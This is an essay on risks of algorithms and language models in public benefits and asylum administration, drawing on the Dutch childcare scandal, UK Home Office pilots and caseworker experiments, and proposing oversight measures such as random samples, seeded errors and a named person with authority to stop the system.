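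The pilot was the most important safeguard. After the choice of indicators, the expert advice and the correction for bias, the model looked acceptable on old data, and only real applications showed that it was not. Amsterdam was also free to stop, because nobody had promised parliament results within weeks and the city had agreed beforehand to judge the model on what it found and whom it wrongly flagged. In April 2013 the Benefits office had also planned a pilot, with an evaluation in September, but gave it up because of a television broadcast.

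Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to deciding for themselves which applications to investigate. They may also be biased, and no law requires the city to test them for bias on a sample of applications before they start.

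## What applies to more capable AI in public administration

The Dutch risk model only ranked claims. Public bodies now use language models to summarise files, search policy documents and advise staff on individual cases, which gives the software a more direct role in decisions. Caseworkers at the Benefits office never saw a claim's score, but officials who use a language model read its output and may rely on it instead of the file.

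### Language models in government offices

The British Home Office uses two such tools in asylum cases. One summarises the applicant's interview, whose transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official notes about the applicant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the suspension of both tools, the Home Office fully rolled out the search tool in July 2025 and the interview tool in April 2026.

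The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that, in pilots in 2024, officials with an AI summary got through the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than colleagues without one. Technical specialists read every summary first and withheld 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The department then checked a sample of decisions and found about the same quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about good summaries, but it doesn't show how bad ones would affect decisions, because the specialists had already removed those.

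In April 2026 the responsible minister was asked in a parliamentary question how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. In his written answer, *Asylum*, Norris (2026) replied that officials must read all the evidence before they decide, and that the department regularly checks interviews and decisions. He did not mention anyone checking each summary before use. If 9% of summaries are still faulty, 90 in every 1,000 will reach an official. A newer model would probably produce fewer faulty summaries, but someone would have to measure that.

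The time saved is also hard to reconcile with the duty to read everything. Several officials told the evaluators that they find their way back into a case more quickly, which may explain some of the 23 minutes. But an official who reads the whole transcript as closely as before, and a summary as well, is unlikely to take a third less time.

In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers at non-profit organisations tried a chatbot that answers questions about benefit programmes. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Their use of the chatbot tended to decline during the pilot, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

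The US federal government is short of people to do the checking. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs plans to keep people processing claims, but that, according to a member of Congress, some employees find its claims technology produces incorrect information. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, says the department no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop. He wants agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks, to do the work and report back, with minimal access rights and continuous monitoring. Rojas was talking about government IT in general, but a benefits office that has lost its caseworkers could make the same argument.

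### Experiments on human review

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against better evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned, and to give it less weight when it does not.

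Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow algorithms more than human experts, and whether they follow predictions more readily when these match a stereotype. Participants assessed teachers and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first two experiments, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert.

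The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, which took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. It may have, but civil servants could also differ from the earlier participants in other ways. People may also answer a survey about a teacher more carefully than they work through a pile of files. Comparing an algorithm with an expert would also show no difference if participants trusted both too much.

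*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of advice that caseworkers now get from chatbots. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles and gave each 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong, varying the number from 0 to 21 between caseworkers.

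The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. With the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, caseworkers scored 57%. With the best, which were right at least 96% of the time, they scored 76%. To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers looked at 35 questions that had appeared with one:

| Caseworkers who answered correctly | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
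|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium questions | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong advice did the most damage on questions that caseworkers would usually have got right alone. A chatbot with these effects would help on balance if it were right more than about one time in six on hard questions, but more than four times in five on easy ones. The second figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but the difference suggests that an agency should not judge a tool by its average accuracy.

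The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. The experiment was in some ways hard on the caseworkers, because Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to look anything up. On the other hand, more than a third failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely, and the researchers kept them in the analysis because divided attention is normal in this work.

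Doctors did better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians gave 736 answers, alone and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one, which works out to roughly 110 answers corrected and 22 made worse.

### Should the law rely on a human reviewer?

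Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argued that people cannot reliably do what these documents expect of them. In one study he cites, police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and so detained more people.

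Green also thinks such rules do harm. If everyone assumes that a caseworker will catch the mistakes, an agency can adopt a poor algorithm with less scrutiny and blame the caseworker afterwards. The finance ministry's defence of the risk model fits this argument well, because it relied on the caseworkers.

There is some evidence against Green's view. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes an American child welfare hotline where staff overrode many of the wrong risk scores that a fault had produced. Green himself mentions it as an exception. The hotline staff could compare each score with other information about the family, whereas Dutch caseworkers had no score to compare with a parent's documents.

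In the 2026 experiments, people did better with a language model than without one, which raises a different objection. Green accepts that advice can improve people's accuracy but claims that they are bad at choosing when to ignore it. The Los Angeles results support that claim. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, but would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. These studies support giving staff an accurate tool, but they give little reason to rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes.

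Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, instead of relying on a reviewer in each case. They would have to include evidence that any human oversight works, which would force them to run the experiment that the Benefits office never ran. They would then need public approval, which is a weaker protection because the Dutch parliament of 2013 might well have voted for the risk model.

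### Reasons that a reviewer can check

Analysts could read the weight of every indicator in the risk model. A modern language model has billions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it wrote a particular sentence. Unlike the risk model, though, it can write a reason for every case.

That could have helped Maria, but only if the reason was true. A language model's explanation of its output is not a record of how it produced that output. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make such advice seem more credible, and Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust even when unrelated to how the algorithm worked. More capable AI may therefore replace the missing reasons of the Dutch case with persuasive but unreliable ones.

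Pointing a caseworker to something in the file is safer than giving an explanation, because the caseworker can look it up. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) describes two other models at the Dutch tax authority that illustrate the difference. A simple model for VAT refunds raised the share of selected returns that contained errors from 17% to 34%. A model for income tax was less effective because it could not indicate where the error might be, so inspectors had to go through the whole return.

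Similarly, in the physicians' results, answers were more often correct when the doctors judged that at least one cited source supported them. The Home Office left references to the transcript out of its pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, and some officials said this limited the time they saved.

An official who follows every reference in a language model's summary will still miss a case note that the model overlooked. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's file but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

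### Learning from past decisions

The risk model learned from caseworkers' decisions, including those that followed an unanswered letter. An agency that buys access to a general language model usually avoids this problem, because the model does not learn from the agency's files. The problem returns if the agency trains the model on its old decisions or gives it some as examples to follow. Agencies will be tempted to do this, since old decisions are their largest supply of worked cases. A model trained on the Benefits office's files from 2014 to 2019 would have learned to stop a parent's benefit after one unanswered letter, and would have written a fluent explanation of the decision.

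A mistake can also recur even if the model isn't trained on it. Suppose Maria sends her bank statements, a clerk fails to register them, and the model writes a summary for her file saying that she did not provide evidence. When she applies again a year later, the model reads the file and mentions a previous failure to provide evidence. The new caseworker sees what looks like a pattern, but it all comes from one clerk's mistake. To prevent this, an agency could label text written by a model and keep it separate from the original documents, which takes little work if done from the start.

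### Agreement is still not accuracy

Managers at the Benefits office treated their staff's agreement with the risk model as a sign of quality. An agency could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot by judging it on how often staff accept its suggestions. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. By that measure, a chatbot that was wrong nearly half the time would have looked about as good as a perfect one.

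Surveys of users have a similar weakness. In the Home Office pilot, only 26 officials answered a survey, and 77% of them felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly. Someone who quickly understands a case from a summary that leaves something out will also feel that it helped.

Text is also harder to score than a yes-or-no selection. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's answer can be partly correct. If a summary reports nine facts accurately but omits a tenth that the case depends on, a reviewer who counts correct statements will give it a high mark.

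### More capacity, and more work to fill it

The Benefits office based the number of claims it reviewed on how many caseworkers it had. The tax side of the organisation worked the same way. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, it found about a million potential errors in tax returns a year, but inspectors could check only about 350,000 of them, and nobody weighed the cost of extra staff against the extra revenue they would bring in.

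Language models could loosen this limit, which would help parents. Software can send the reminders that caseworkers often skipped and explain in plain language which month's invoice is missing, in Portuguese if the parent needs it. It could also read all twelve bank statements as thoroughly as the first.

But if managers use the time AI saves to make each person finish more files, staff will have no more time for judgement than the intensive supervision teams had.

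The number of files may rise anyway, because the public can also use language models. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions in which AI led to a surge in requests or claims. Some German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

Such a surge would have been good for the Dutch parents, who rarely objected. Caseworkers cut or stopped benefits for some of the people the model selected. If half of those who lost benefits had objected with a chatbot's help, the office would have received about 31,000 objections instead of 3,700. Some parents would have recovered their money, but the office already had a backlog with 3,700. Schmitz and colleagues warn that a government can stop a flood of requests most quickly by adding obstacles such as fees,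 which often make the service harder to reach for people who need it.

### One summary for everyone

The Dutch checks all depended on the same office's file, and a shared AI summary could make this dependence worse. If a caseworker, an objection officer and the office's lawyer in court all start from the same summary, they may all overlook the same missing document. The person concerned could point out the gap if they saw the summary, but according to Alsherif and Deen, asylum applicants in Britain cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews.

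Using a second model to review the first model's summaries would help if it checked them against the original documents and made different mistakes. If 90 of 1,000 summaries omitted something important and the reviewing model caught two-thirds of them, 30 would remain. Another reviewer with the same success rate would leave 10 if its errors were independent of the first reviewer's. But if both reviewers were the same model with the same instructions, the second would probably miss most of the same 30, and those summaries would then have passed two reviews.

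However, clear text could prevent some of the old misunderstandings. A plain sentence in the file would have been much harder to misread than the "1x1" tick box that Enbergs and colleagues describe.

### A harsh rule applied to everyone

The all-or-nothing rule is the part of the Dutch case that better AI would make more dangerous. The model's selections led caseworkers to review fewer than one in a hundred childcare claimants a year, so most parents with a small gap in their payments never heard about it from caseworkers. An agent that could read every file would have found nearly all of these gaps, and each finding would have been correct.

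Suppose that 2% of the 520,000 recipients in a year, or 10,400 parents, were short by the same amount as Anna. The share of parents is invented:

| Files examined | Parents found | Total to repay in proportion | Total under the all-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 104 | about €39,000 | about €1.6 million |
| All | 10,400 | about €3.9 million | about €157 million |

This example involves no discrimination or factual errors, and a reviewer who compared each of the 10,400 decisions with the file would confirm them all. Limited capacity had accidentally protected parents, and an agency that removes that limit needs to examine its rules first.

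A capable model might also have detected the problem. The office could have asked it to list every case in which the repayment was more than ten times the parent's mistake, or to set out, as the Rotterdam judges did, the arguments for a proportional reading of the Childcare Act. But someone at the office would have had to ask and pass on an unwelcome answer.

### Random samples

An agency can draw files at random, including files the system approved or ranked low, and have experienced staff decide them from the original documents without seeing the system's output. Comparing the two sets of decisions shows how often the system misses something and how often it raises a false alarm.

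An agency would need to review roughly 350 files to estimate an error rate of about 9% to within three percentage points. Officials in the Home Office's comparison group took about 72 minutes to review a transcript, judging by the reported savings. At that rate, the reading alone would take about 420 hours, or ten to eleven weeks of one person's work. A national agency can spare that time, but it has to repeat the review whenever the supplier changes the model.

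Staff who share a mistaken reading of the law will repeat it in the sample, so they should also record the size of the person's mistake and what it cost her. In Anna's case they would have written €420 next to €15,120, and a manager without legal training could have seen that the second was 36 times the first.

### Seeded errors

Besides checking a random sample to measure the system, an agency can measure its reviewers by inserting known mistakes into a model's summaries or draft decisions and counting how many the caseworkers catch. The Los Angeles experiment is a good template. The Home Office could have used the 9% of summaries that its specialists withheld, giving copies to officials who were not deciding those cases.

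With 100 planted errors, an agency can estimate the share that staff catch to within about ten percentage points. Most of the work is in preparing the errors. For the questions in Los Angeles, two experts had to confirm each correct answer. Errors planted in closed files can't end up in a real decision, but staff who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully, so the result will overstate how many errors they usually catch. Planting errors in live work is more realistic, but the agency needs a reliable way to remove every one before the decision goes out, and staff may resent being tested this way.

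The method also covers only mistakes that someone thought to plant. In 2014 few people at the Benefits office would have thought to plant a correct application of the all-or-nothing rule as a mistake.

### Reversal rates by group

The agency can also count how often objection officers and courts reverse its decisions, separately for groups such as single parents or people without Dutch nationality. A higher rate for one group suggests the original decisions about its members were worse. This takes little work, apart from getting lawful access to data on sensitive characteristics.

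Reversal rates can understate errors when decisions are reviewed only after people object. If newcomers rarely object, or object without the right documents, their reversal rate may be low even though many decisions about them were wrong. The agency can avoid this problem by also comparing reversals in the random sample, where nobody has to object.

Sample size is another obstacle. The agency would need about 700 decisions in each group to detect a difference between reversal rates of 10% and 15% with reasonable confidence. The Home Office had 334 cases with summaries in its pilot and acknowledged that this was too few to test fully for differences between groups.

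Selective adherence should be tested more directly, by giving staff files that are identical except for the person's name or nationality. Gosciak and colleagues did something similar with age and gender and found no significant effect on accuracy, but they did not vary ethnicity.

### Someone who can switch it off

These measurements are of little use if nobody has to act on them. An agency should therefore name one person who can stop the system without asking the minister, and agree in advance which results would require stopping it, such as staff catching fewer than half of the planted errors. Palmen's 2017 memo was a good warning, but she could only advise, and the agency did not act on it. The person named should also be senior, because giving the job to a team leader raises Green's worry about blaming frontline staff for decisions made above them.

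The person also needs to know which AI systems are in use. California reported no high-risk systems in 2025 and six in 2026, including some it had failed to report the year before, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

If the Home Office switched off its summaries for 10,000 cases, and they really save 23 minutes each, officials would need about 3,800 extra hours, or more than two years of one person's work, which is manageable. But at an agency where AI agents handle whole cases and most of the caseworkers have left, a stop could mean that no claimants get paid, and few officials would order one over a suspicious difference between two groups. Such an agency could switch the system off for a week each year and have its remaining staff handle claims by hand. This would delay some payments, but it would show how many people the agency has to keep.
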